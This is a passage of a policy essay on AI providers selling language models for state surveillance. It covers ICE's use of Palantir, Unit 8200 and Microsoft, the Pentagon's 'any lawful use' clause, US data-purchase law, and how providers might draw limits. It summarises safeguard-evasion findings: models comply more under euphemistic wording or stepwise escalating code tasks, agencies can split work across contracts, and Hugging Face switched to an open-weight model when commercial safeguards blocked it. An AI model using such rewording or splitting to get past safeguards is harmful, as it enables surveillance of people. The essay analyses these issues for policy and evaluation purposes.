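Palantir technology also handles tips from the public. A language model writes a short summary of each tip and categorizes it so that staff can deal with urgent ones first, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. DHS classifies this use as "not high-impact", but a wrong summary could send officers to the wrong family or delay the response to a genuine report of trafficking.

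Both tools use "commercially available" language models, which could come from almost any provider. The provider matters because sorting tips for ICE would need OpenAI's approval and comes close to breaking Anthropic's rule against suggesting whom to investigate. A provider that doesn't ask its integrators what they have built could first learn from a government inventory that its model is doing this.

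US immigration enforcement also uses population scoring. Tech Policy Press describes a "Hurricane Score" used to predict which non-citizens in alternative-to-detention programmes will fail to comply. It also reports that Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, misidentified the same woman twice during a raid, although ICE had called the app's results "definitive".

### How Palantir responded

Palantir has continued to work for ICE, which renewed the ImmigrationOS project in late September 2025. That December, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some Palantir employees were discussing whether to end the contract if ICE acted outside the law or violated the company's civil liberties principles. The newspaper could not establish whether senior executives were involved, and Palantir declined to comment. In February 2026, the month after 404 Media's report on ELITE, the Department of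 Homeland Security signed an agreement to buy up to $1 billion of Palantir's products.

The argument for staying is serious, but it depends on officers obeying the law. Congress decides whom the United States may deport, ICE enforces those laws, and software that finds the right address may spare other households a raid. The department also points out that Palantir has been a contractor for 14 years, through several administrations. But employees asked what the company would do if officers broke the law, and Palantir has given no public answer. It also can't plead ignorance as Microsoft did, because it built these tools for ICE and knew their purpose.

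### Unanswered letters to Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have faced requests to act, but not proof of misuse. EFF wrote to both companies in 2024 to ask whether they were keeping their human rights promises, and wrote again after Microsoft's decision in September 2025. According to EFF, Google has not given a substantive reply and Amazon did not acknowledge the request. Amazon's silence is notable because, according to The Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to Amazon's cloud. No public evidence shows whether the unit moved them, or whether Amazon asked what they were or refused them.

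### How did the monitoring come to light?

| Customer and product | Who found out | What the supplier did | Time taken | Did the monitoring stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Unit 8200, using Microsoft's cloud and AI | Journalists, through leaked documents and sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence | Found no breach in May 2025, then disabled some services in September | 50 days after the main report, over three years after the project began | Probably not |
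| Apparent Chinese state users, planning monitoring tools with ChatGPT | OpenAI | Banned the accounts | Not published | Unknown; at least one tool apparently used another model |
| A person linked to Chinese law enforcement, using ChatGPT to plan and write reports | OpenAI | Refused one request and later banned the account | At least two weeks after the refusal | No sign that it did |
| ICE, using Palantir's tools | Journalists, with some details from Palantir staff and the department's own inventory | Kept the contract | No change | No |
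| Unit 8200, reportedly planning to use Amazon's cloud | Journalists, through Israeli intelligence sources | No public response | No change | Unknown |

Journalists uncovered three of the five cases, relying heavily on people inside the customer or the supplier. OpenAI found the other two through its own monitoring. No supplier's own checks led it to cut off a government that was paying it under a contract. Microsoft came closest, but it searched the right records only after reporters told it what to look for. There are ways to find such uses earlier, but they require a supplier to see more than Microsoft allowed itself to see.

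Publicly known cases are a biased sample, so these five cannot show how often monitoring happens or how suppliers usually respond. Leaks tend to come from large, controversial programmes with many staff. OpenAI chooses which of its bans to publish. A security service that runs a downloaded model on its own network may leave no trace that outsiders could find.

Local police forces are missing from the table for a similar reason. They widely use commercial surveillance products, such as Flock's number plate cameras. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media said that much of today's surveillance comes from companies "that very few people have heard of". A language model inside one of these companies' products would attract much less attention than a Microsoft contract with an army.

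The bias also hides good behaviour, because a supplier that turns down an interior ministry or declines to renew its contract has little reason to announce it and may have promised to keep the talks confidential. Suppliers may therefore refuse state customers more often than the public record suggests.

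## Is it enough that the monitoring is lawful?

When reporters asked about Unit 8200's recordings of Palestinians' calls, the Israeli military replied that it followed international law. An "any lawful use" clause makes legality the contract's standard too, so the provider has no ground for objecting to a use that the law allows. The Pentagon demanded the clause from all its AI suppliers in 2026, and Anthropic refused.

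### The case for accepting any lawful use

In a democracy, elected legislators decide how far the state may watch people, and courts check that officials keep to those decisions. Voters can remove a government that goes too far, but they can't remove the executives of OpenAI or Anthropic. A provider that forbids what the law allows is making public policy without a mandate, and its policy could be a bad one. People who welcome a company's veto on surveillance may later see an owner who dislikes tax audits or civil rights investigations stop officials from using its models for them.

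A senior Pentagon official complained that negotiating each use with a supplier was unworkable and that there was a lot of grey area around Anthropic's limits, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told the magazine that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

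A supplier that might withdraw in a crisis is also a risk, even if it has good reasons. Replacing a model that staff rely on can take months. The Brennan Center, a US law institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, warns that depending on commercial AI gives the Pentagon less visibility into its most sensitive systems and less control over them. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

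Refusing to analyse bought data may also do harm. In a 2022 report on commercially available information, a panel advising the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, concluded that the agencies would be at a "significant disadvantage" to foreign adversaries and others if they lost certain datasets, CBS News reported. If Americans think the purchases go too far, Congress can ban them.

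### The case against

Legislators had little reason to forbid the state to read everyone's messages when it could not do so. During the Vietnam War, the US Army's CONUS Intel programme used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid to identify forum users, 100,000 attempts would cost at most $400,000. One interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said that the limit on surveillance had already moved from collecting data to analysing it. Language models now weaken that limit too.

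Some existing rules protect people only if a human reads the material. When the NSA picks up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, its reports replace each American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request. A model can often work out who USP1 is from the rest of the report, with no request on record. Agencies must also delete most unreviewed messages after five years, unless a senior official certifies in writing that they have intelligence value. As Just Security points out, a model can draft such justifications far faster than any official can assess them. An agency could fully comply with both rules and still leave almost everyone unprotected.

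Secrecy weakens the argument from elections, since voters can't punish a government for a programme they have never heard of. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* recounts that the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. The public debate that led Congress to restrict the programme and then end it began only with Edward Snowden's leak. The agency still refuses to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702, the law that lets it target foreigners abroad. If the secret court that supervises this collection has considered AI, its analysis is classified.

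Secret oversight does find some abuses. The same court found "persistent and widespread" violations in the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, including searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. But the court does not supervise collection under Executive Order 12333, which is probably much larger.

### How can a US agency buy location data without a warrant?

Suppose a military intelligence office suspects that a foreign group the government has designated as terrorist has supporters in an American city of 300,000 adults. The office might proceed as follows.

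1. A weather app records where its users' phones go, and the company behind it sells the records to a data broker. The users agreed to this somewhere in the app's terms.
2. The office buys a year of these records for the whole city, and buys browsing histories from another broker.
3. A model on the office's classified network notes where each phone spends the night. From the address, it works out who probably owns the phone.
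4. The model adds public posts and writes a page on each person's routines, contacts and opinions.
5. An analyst asks who might sympathise with the group. The model returns 400 names, and the office passes some of them to the FBI.

No judge has to approve any of this. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has applied it to phone location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), it held that police also conduct a search when they obtain even a few hours of location data from a company like Google.

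Agencies reply that these cases concern records the government compels a company to produce, whereas a broker sells its records willingly. The wording of *Chatrie* gives some support to both sides. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court as finding a "reasonable expectation of privacy in records about his cell phone's location", which suggests that the records deserve protection whoever holds them. But the Court said the intrusion occurred when police "demanded" the information, and it did not decide whether a purchase counts. For now, officials need a warrant to make Google reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, but they can buy a record of the same visit from a broker without one.

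Statutes leave a similar gap. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it usually doesn't cover data brokers. *How Law Enforcement and Intelligence Agencies Are Buying Your Data from Brokers* (2023), a report in the record of a House hearing, describes federal agencies buying data to get around both the Act and the Fourth Amendment. Congress has not set clear limits on what the government does with the data it buys, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026).

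The remaining limits are the executive branch's own rules. Executive Order 12333 requires the office to have a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence purpose, and a link to a designated group meets that requirement. The Trump administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and some Palestinian non-profits, so an American's link to such a group may be very slight.

The intelligence agencies also have a policy on "sensitive" commercial data. The 2024 version defined data as sensitive if it contained a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount about their activities that revealed a "pattern of life" over an extended period. Just Security notes that each agency decided what those words meant and which safeguards to apply, and that the policy did not name location tracking as a sensitive category. A signed policy with reporting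 duties has since replaced that version.

The policy has had some effect. In a memorandum, the U.S. Space Force (2026) told its units to apply it to protect Americans' information in the data they buy. In September the intelligence agencies published their first report on their purchases, with some figures on spending and how much sensitive data they buy. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) criticizes federal law enforcement agencies for publishing nothing comparable.

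Executive rules can also disappear quickly. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires AI use to respect the Constitution and privacy law but doesn't explain how, though a more detailed framework was due in September. If a provider had agreed to "any lawful use" on 4 June, its contract would have expanded the next day, without its consent, to cover uses that only the old rules had forbidden.

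### Which proposals would close the gap?

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House of Representatives in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar legislation, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending. Such a ban would probably have kept the hypothetical intelligence office from buying the location records, but the model could still have read everyone's public posts, because that doesn't require a warrant.

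Two bills introduced in the autumn of 2026 deal with cameras that read number plates, one source of tracking data. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants safeguards on the cameras, while Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to bar the federal government from using them (Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*).

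Congress is also divided over whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans in Section 702 data. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued under a one-year approval the court gave in March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Both sides of the argument can cite this episode, because legislators withheld a surveillance power but the agencies can lawfully keep collecting for nine months without it.

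A warrant requirement written for typed search terms would not stop a model that finds people by meaning. The requirement would have to cover what a search returns as well as what an analyst enters. A proposal in Just Security would have Congress go further and make agencies demonstrate that their rules on searching, masking and deletion still work when a model reads the data. This proposal fits the problem best because it covers analysis regardless of how the agency got the data.

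European governments have the same gap to close. *Governance of Data Purchases by European Intelligence Agencies*, from the European think tank interface, recommends applying the existing rules for other bulk personal data to data that agencies buy, and giving oversight bodies complete logs of how agencies use it.

### What counts as mass domestic surveillance?

The Pentagon's answer to worried suppliers was that the law and its own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Whether this is reassuring depends on the definition, and four kinds of monitoring tend to fall outside:

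- messages that an agency collects "incidentally", because an American was in touch with a foreign target
- data that an agency buys
- lists of individually chosen targets that grow very long
- monitoring of people abroad

| Definition | Incidental collection | Bought data | Lists that grow | People abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's usage | Left out | Left out | Left out if the targets are foreigners abroad | Left out |
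| Anthropic's limit in the Pentagon dispute | Apparently left out | Included | No published threshold | Left out |
| OpenAI's published Pentagon terms | Probably left out, since only intentional surveillance counts | Included if the tracking is deliberate | Included for Americans, since the terms set no minimum number | Left out |
| OpenAI's principles for governments | Left out if authorised and limited | Left out if authorised and limited | Left out if authorised and limited | Left out |

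Anthropic's limit is narrower than its public statements might suggest. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reported that the company agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which includes Section 702, but did not agree to the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. That commercial data included location and web browsing records, according to *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, by the US privacy group EPIC. But Section 702 data contains what Americans wrote and said, while most commercial data records only where they went and what they did. Anthropic's distinction makes sense as a test of whether a court has approved the collection procedures, but much less sense as a test of how much the government learns about people.

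Long lists of targets are a problem for every definition that relies on individual suspicion. The NSA had nearly 350,000 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, each chosen individually. AI could make that number much larger. If a model can write a plausible reason for suspecting anyone, an agency can monitor a whole population and call it a long list of suspects. A definition therefore needs a limit on numbers or a check on whether the reasons for suspicion are real.

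A definition of mass surveillance can also be too broad. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that, in a sense, asking an AI to look at any mass collection of data is mass surveillance. That would include the British tool that sorts public responses to government consultations. Asaro also suggested that the Pentagon may talk of grey areas because surveillance really is impossible to define now, or because officials want to do it without saying so. The Pentagon could easily have disproved the second explanation by saying how it defined the term, including whether it covers bought data.

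### Do people abroad deserve less protection?

All four definitions in the table exclude foreigners abroad. Privacy International objects that AI companies with users worldwide treat those outside the United States as "acceptable collateral". The US government can already collect some of these users' messages under Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad who use American email and cloud services.

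Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, traces the distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance to US constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment protects domestic communications, while US law expressly authorises intercepting foreigners' communications abroad. Irion finds no binding international commitment that would restrain the United States, and doubts that the current administration respects the safeguards it has promised Europeans. An "any lawful use" clause therefore gives people abroad very little protection, because so few legal limits apply to monitoring them.

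The usual reply is that a state owes more to its own residents. It can arrest them, tax them and take away their benefits, so what it knows about them is more dangerous. Residents also have to be free to criticise and replace the government, and a government that watches its critics can stop them. Foreign intelligence protects residents from attack, and no country would give it up unless others did too. An independent US oversight board found that collection under Section 702 had helped disrupt terrorist plots.

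This reply justifies different rules, but not an absence of rules. Its best argument is about power, but a state can also have great power over people who aren't its citizens. The Israeli army controls much of daily life in the West Bank, and one of its officers said the archive of calls provided an "excuse" for arrests. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who contacted whom and when. Surveillance can be much more dangerous for some foreigners than for an American at home.

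The reply is also about what states owe, and a provider isn't a state. An American official may have special duties to Americans, but it is not obvious that a company selling subscriptions in dozens of countries does. OpenAI and Anthropic can reasonably help with foreign intelligence for a government they trust, but it is harder to see why either should help record almost every mobile call in a country, as the NSA did in the Bahamas.

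### When the law itself requires scoring

Suppose the country with the fictional Office of Civic Order passes a Civic Trust Act that instructs the office to score every adult from their posts, debts and associations. The Act bars people with low scores from public jobs and foreign travel. The parliament was elected, its vote was public, and the country's highest court upheld the law. The office then asks a provider for a model under an "any lawful use" clause.

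The clause would permit everything the office wants. To refuse, the provider would have to say that the law was wrong, which the clause was meant to make unnecessary. Supporters can answer that they meant the clause only for democracies with independent courts. That is a sensible restriction, and OpenAI's principles contain a version of it. But before a sale, the provider will usually have to decide which governments qualify, so it still has to judge them.

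The parliament's election win isn't enough to justify the Act either. The parliament's authority depends on people being able to vote it out, and the Act punishes them for whom they know and what they post. Fewer people will organise against a government that can take away their jobs for doing so. Unlike an ordinary bad law, such as an unfair tax, the Act therefore damages the democratic process that is supposed to justify it.

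Real cases are less stark. A provider could have called the Dutch SyRI system lawful until a court in The Hague ruled otherwise in 2020. No EU country could legalise the scheme in the Civic Trust Act, because the AI Act's ban on social scoring overrides national law. An "any lawful use" standard would therefore forbid the scheme in France and permit it in a non-EU country that had just legalised it, even though the model and the harm would be the same.

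### Which parts of each argument survive?

The objection to vetoes over individual operations is strong. Officials need to know the limits before they start to rely on a model, and they shouldn't have to ask a company's permission during an emergency. But this objection is about when and how to set limits, and writing them into the contract resolves it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance had been in force for about two years before the Pentagon treated it as a threat.

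The argument that a practice has a democratic mandate is strong where legislators have openly considered it and courts can review it. The argument is much weaker for AI analysis of bought data, which Congress has neither approved nor banned, and for programmes that the public can't see. If Congress debated such analysis and permitted it under a warrant, a provider would have a much weaker case for refusing. But a vote in favour of population scoring that punishes dissent wouldn't remove the reason to refuse it.

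A company that refuses to sell something is also not governing. The Pentagon can buy from eight other companies, so Anthropic's refusal deprived the Pentagon of a preferred supplier but left its legal powers intact. A provider's refusal comes closest to a veto when no substitute exists. Claude was at one point the only model cleared for some top-secret work through Amazon's government cloud. A provider in that position owes its customer clear terms and enough notice to find a replacement.

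## Where can a provider draw the line?

A provider that wants limits beyond the law has to decide what those limits should depend on. There are four main options:

- the customer: refuse certain governments or agencies, whatever they ask for
- the function: refuse to score or track individuals, whoever asks
- the data and the consequence: allow analysis unless it joins data from unrelated parts of people's lives or leads directly to penalties
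- oversight: allow analysis only where a court, inspector or regulator outside the agency can check it

OpenAI mixes all four in its principles for national security partnerships. They give very different answers when a provider applies them one at a time. Suppose a provider receives six requests:

1. A welfare agency wants to score claimants for fraud risk from its own records, so that inspectors know which files to check.
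2. Detectives want a summary of the messages on one suspect's phone, which they seized under a warrant.
3. An immigration agency wants to screen the social media accounts of everyone who applies for a visa.
4. An intelligence office wants to join a year of bought phone locations for a whole city to names and addresses.
5. A police force wants to flag posts about protests.
6. A contractor wants code for a database that gives each person an ID, a points total and a status, and doesn't state its purpose.

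All six come from a country with free elections and independent courts, and none of the agencies has a known record of abuse.

| Request | Customer line | Function line | Data and consequence line | Oversight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud score | Allow | Refuse | Allow if a high score leads only to a file check | Allow if a regulator can inspect the model |
| One suspect's phone, under warrant | Allow | Refuse, unless the rule exempts warrants | Allow | Allow |
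| All visa applicants' social media | Allow | Refuse | Probably refuse | Unclear; rejected applicants abroad may have no court to go to |
| Bought location data on a city | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse unless an inspector can examine the searches |
| Protest posts | Allow | Unclear; flagging a post may or may not mean tracking its author | Depends on what the police do with the posts | Depends on whether a court or inspector can see what the police flag |
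| Code for an unexplained database | Allow | Allow | Impossible to tell | Impossible to tell |

### Refusing certain governments or agencies

A provider that draws the line by customer would treat all six requests the same way. If they came from a country that jails its critics, it would refuse every one, including the summary of the suspect's phone. This rule is crude, but it suits cases where the customer is the problem. It would keep a model from the police in Xinjiang without anyone having to read their prompts, so it also works for air-gapped networks, where the provider can't see prompts after delivery.

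A test based on whether a government is democratic misses abuse by governments that look respectable. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can support authoritarian practices under any form of government, and gives predictive policing by US police departments as one example. The Netherlands would have passed almost any test of democracy while its tax administration was ruining families over childcare benefits.

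A provider can reduce both problems by judging agencies instead of countries. It might then sell to a health ministry but not to the secret police in the same country. However, an excluded agency can get around this rule without rewording its request if another buyer, such as the health ministry, an integrator, a university or a government IT department, places the order.

Staff can apply a published list of countries or agencies very consistently. Disagreements arise instead when the list is written, because the people writing it have to decide, for example, whether a strategically important ally with a poor human rights record belongs on it.

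### Refusing certain functions

A provider can draw the line by what a tool does and apply it to all governments alike, so it doesn't have to judge regimes. It would then refuse to support visa screening or citywide tracking even when a friendly democracy asks.

A line based on function can also stop police work that few people would object to. Anthropic forbids customers to track a person by analysing communications collected earlier, and mentions "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". Read literally, this rules out summarising the contents of the suspect's phone, even though a judge approved the search. The policy allows legal research and analysis by police, but not for purposes it prohibits elsewhere, so detectives would probably need a government exception. The welfare fraud score raises a similar problem, because a line based on function would restrict an ordinary audit tool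 in the same way as a loyalty ranking.

Customers can reword a request most easily here, because so much depends on what they call the task. "Score" can become "priority for support", and "tracking" can become "mobility analysis". The provider's staff will never read most requests, so the model often has to recognise the actual task.

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested how well five leading models manage this, using 138 scenarios based on historical methods of authoritarian rule, at six levels of disguise. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the blunt requests, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. The models complied more often when the wording was euphemistic. When asked for a routine change to a program openly written for repression, all five made it almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what the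 database was for.

AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human raters. But the failures with code were so frequent that scoring errors are unlikely to explain them.

Newer models do better. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the test's July leaderboard, which covered 20 models and 103 private scenarios. The site's commentary is unreliable and sometimes contradicts its own figures, so only the scores are worth using. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91.3% of the requests. It resisted 22 of 24 in which a coding job became more harmful step by step, while GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, resisted one of 21. By then Anthropic was using the test to train Claude, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, so Claude's score may overstate how well it would recognise other kinds of disguise.

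*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* found similar gaps in the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain-language surveillance requests. It wrote code to match a list of phone numbers to names, phone companies and past data breaches. Asked to help suppress protests, it declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how a state could find organisers by combining camera footage, phone records and posts. The researchers chose requests to show the range of possible answers, so the 60% rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in normal use. Some of the requests, such as a design for a camera network, could also come from legitimate customers.

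Human reviewers would not remove the inconsistency. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether an AI agent had followed a written policy in 120 customer service conversations. They agreed on 65%. After meeting to settle the criteria, they agreed on 74%, but both had also begun to answer "compliant" more often, which makes agreement by chance more likely. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.31 after the meeting. A study of two people judging customer service is weak evidence about surveillance reviewers, who might have better training. But deciding whether flagging a post means tracking its author is probably no easier than judging those conversations.

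A provider could measure how vague a rule is before adopting it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes collecting many reasonable interpreters' verdicts on the same case and measuring how much they differ. If ten trained reviewers split five to five on the protest posts, the rule is too vague, and more training won't fix it.

### Looking at the data and the consequences

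A provider can draw the line based on the data a tool uses and the consequences it triggers. The provider could then approve one welfare fraud score and reject another that performs the same function, if the second draws on claimants' social media or stops their payments automatically. The EU's ban on social scoring works roughly this way.

A line based on combining unrelated data and imposing penalties misses monitoring that uses a single source and punishes nobody. For example, the police might only collect and store public posts about protests. People who hear about the collection may still stop posting, as Wikipedia readers seem to have avoided articles on terrorism after the Snowden revelations.

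An agency can get around this line in two ways. It can buy phone locations, load them into its own database and describe them to the provider as internal records. It can also split the work into separate contracts, such as one for extracting facts from posts, another for matching names to addresses and a third for ranking cases. A reviewer who saw only one of these contracts would have little reason to object.

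Consistency is harder here than with a customer list, because reviewers can disagree about what counts as "unrelated". Suppose a visa applicant has posted angrily about a war. One careful reviewer might think the posts are relevant to whether the applicant is dangerous, while another might think they reflect only the applicant's politics. Both reviewers would also rely on the agency's own account of what happens to applicants it flags.

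### Requiring outside oversight

A line based on oversight leaves most policy questions to public institutions, so it is the easiest to defend against the charge that companies are governing. Summarising the messages on the suspect's phone easily meets this standard, because a judge approved the search and, if the case goes to trial, the defence can challenge the summary by comparing it with the messages.

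In its version, OpenAI asks for officials with "appropriate authority, expertise, and access" and suggests adding technical checks, such as audit logs, to riskier projects. It also recognises that a human reviewer may defer to the model or lack the time to assess its work. A signature from such a reviewer doesn't amount to oversight, and a supervisor inside the agency can't provide outside oversight.

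This line is weak because overseers may approve the harm. A secret court repeatedly authorised the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and in the invented country with the Civic Trust Act, the highest court upheld a law that scores every adult. Overseers also tend to protect their own country's residents, so an inspector might find nothing wrong with recording every call in another country.

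An agency can meet an oversight requirement just by naming an overseer, and an internal ethics board may sound convincing. The provider can test the claim with factual questions, such as whether the body can open the logs without the agency's permission, whether it has ever stopped a programme, and whether the people affected learn enough to complain. In the Dutch SyRI system, nobody told people that a risk report on them existed.

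Reviewers could agree on most of those facts and still disagree about whether the oversight is good enough. The US court that supervises Section 702 found that the FBI had repeatedly broken the rules on searches. One reviewer could take this as proof that the court does its job, while another could conclude that it failed to prevent years of abuse.

### What do existing standards ask of sellers?

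The *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* have given companies an international standard for this kind of judgement since the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They apply to every company, though they create no new legal obligations. They describe a responsibility to respect human rights that exists "over and above compliance with national laws", so a provider that accepts them can't justify a sale just by showing that the customer's plan is legal.

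The company's duty depends on how it is involved:

- If it causes the harm, it should stop.
- If it contributes to harm that someone else causes, it should stop contributing and use its influence to reduce what remains.
- If its product is only linked to the harm through a business relationship, it should weigh its influence over the customer, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself damage people's rights.

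A provider that trained a model specifically to grade citizens' loyalty would be contributing to the harm. If an integrator built the provider's ordinary model into such a system without telling the provider, the provider would probably only be linked to the harm. Its position would get worse if it learned of the system and kept supplying the model.

The UN expects companies to carry out "due diligence", which means assessing possible harm, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works and reporting on it. A company should do this before a new relationship begins and repeat it as circumstances change. It should also consult the people who might be harmed or, if that is impossible, independent experts. A provider can't consult all two million adults who would be scored, but it could ask local lawyers how the ministry used its last surveillance system.

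In *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020), the State Department asked American companies to review voluntary guidance on selling surveillance products to foreign governments. The guidance covers products with "intended or unintended" surveillance capabilities, according to Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020). A general-purpose language model fits that description, but it falls outside the EU's export rule for products "specially designed" for covert surveillance.

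The guidance sets out eight things for a seller to do:

1. Consider how someone could misuse the product.
2. Check the human rights record of the particular agency, not only the country.
3. Read the country's laws on surveillance and free expression.
4. Investigate resellers and anyone else who might end up with the product.
5. Adapt the product to the risk, for example by removing some capabilities.
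6. Write limits on use into the contract and set up a channel for complaints.
7. Keep checking after the sale, and check again before renewing the contract.
8. Report publicly at least once a year.

It also lists warning signs, such as vague surveillance laws, a lack of independent courts and an agency's close ties to an abusive security service. A warning sign is a reason to investigate further, but doesn't by itself mean the seller should cancel the deal.

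Some of the State Department's advice suits AI providers unusually well. The department recommended that sellers offer cloud access rather than install the product on the customer's premises, and use licence keys that need regular renewal rather than permanent ones, so that they can cut off a customer who misuses the product. It also suggested that sellers reserve the right to cut off access at their "sole discretion". A provider that installs a model permanently on a foreign ministry's air-gapped network gives up most of this protection.

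In 2020 the US government advised companies to put limits on use into their contracts with foreign governments, but the guidance doesn't cover sales to American agencies. In 2026 the Pentagon told its own AI suppliers to remove such limits. The two positions are consistent if Congress and the US courts provide the safeguards that sellers should look for abroad. The difference is harder to defend for location data that agencies buy, because Congress has not restricted these purchases and courts don't review them.

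It is uncertain how much these standards change what companies sell. BIS's *Human Rights FAQs* (2023) refer exporters to the State Department's guidance. When the US government removed Sandvine, a network equipment company, from the Entity List, it commended the company's new human rights checks, according to Law360's *Implementing Human Rights Due Diligence*. Being on the list had made it hard for Sandvine to buy American technology, so the company had a very strong reason to improve. A provider under no such pressure could fill in the same forms and still approve every sale.

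### Won't someone else do the work anyway?

If a ministry can get the same result from another company or a free model, refusing costs the provider money without protecting anyone. ITIF (2019), a Washington technology policy think tank, raised a commercial version of this worry about the State Department's draft guidance. ITIF supported the guidance's aim but warned against harming American jobs and technological leadership.

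Several cases support the objection. The Diplomat's *US Issues Human Rights Guidelines for Exporters of Surveillance Tech* (2020) reported that Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, won a government contract in 2018 to install 150,000 cameras in New Delhi, so the buyer didn't need an American seller. Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings of Palestinians' calls off Microsoft's servers within days of the first report. The developers whose accounts OpenAI banned in February 2025 seem to have run their monitoring tool on Meta's Llama.

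Switching language models can be quick. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis. It successfully used GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead, according to Live in the Future. Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most police forces, but flagging protest posts is much easier than reconstructing a cyberattack. Many open-weight models would readily comply with such requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted only 11.7% of the requests on the July leaderboard.

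Other evidence suggests that replacement takes time once an agency depends on a model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude in strikes in the Middle East hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. His order gave the Pentagon up to six months to do so. A substitute may also be worse at the hardest tasks, such as linking anonymous accounts to real people.

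These individual cases don't show how much monitoring a refusal has prevented, but they suggest where refusing is most likely to matter. The State Department asks sellers to consider whether a product is widely available or offers "a unique or custom capability". Refusing to summarise public posts would achieve little, because dozens of models can do that. Refusing to train a special model, send engineers or provide the strongest reasoning could deny an agency something it can't easily replace.

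Whether refusal is worthwhile when it changes nothing is a moral question. A doctor asked to assist at an interrogation under torture shouldn't agree just because another doctor would. Similarly, under the UN principles, a company that contributes to abuse should stop, and the principles don't list the existence of other suppliers as an excuse. Someone who judges actions only by their results would disagree, but should still count any delay, extra cost or loss of quality that the refusal causes.

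### Does refusing give up influence?

A provider that turns an agency away can't advise it, see how it uses AI or ask it to change. OpenAI argues that carefully structured engagement can help agencies with weak rules identify risks and write better guidance, though in some cases the rules may have to change before it supplies anything. The refused agency may also move to an open-weight model on its own network, where no provider can see how it is used.

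There is some evidence that suppliers can influence state customers by staying. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years without complaint. Under the UN principles, a company should use its influence before it leaves, and increase that influence where it can, for example by acting with other companies.

The evidence from suppliers that stayed after reports of abuse is weaker. Palantir has worked for ICE since 2011, and there is no public sign that this has restrained the agency, although such restraint would rarely become public. Microsoft still supplies the Israeli defence ministry, and withdrawing some services probably didn't end the surveillance.

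A provider can also have influence by refusing. Four days after Anthropic's public refusal, OpenAI announced contract wording that covered Americans' purchased data. A provider's advice also carries more weight if the customer believes the provider might leave. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes federal procurement rules in development that would make AI companies grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A provider that had signed such terms could still give advice, but the agency would be free to ignore it, so almost all of the provider's influence would come before it signed.

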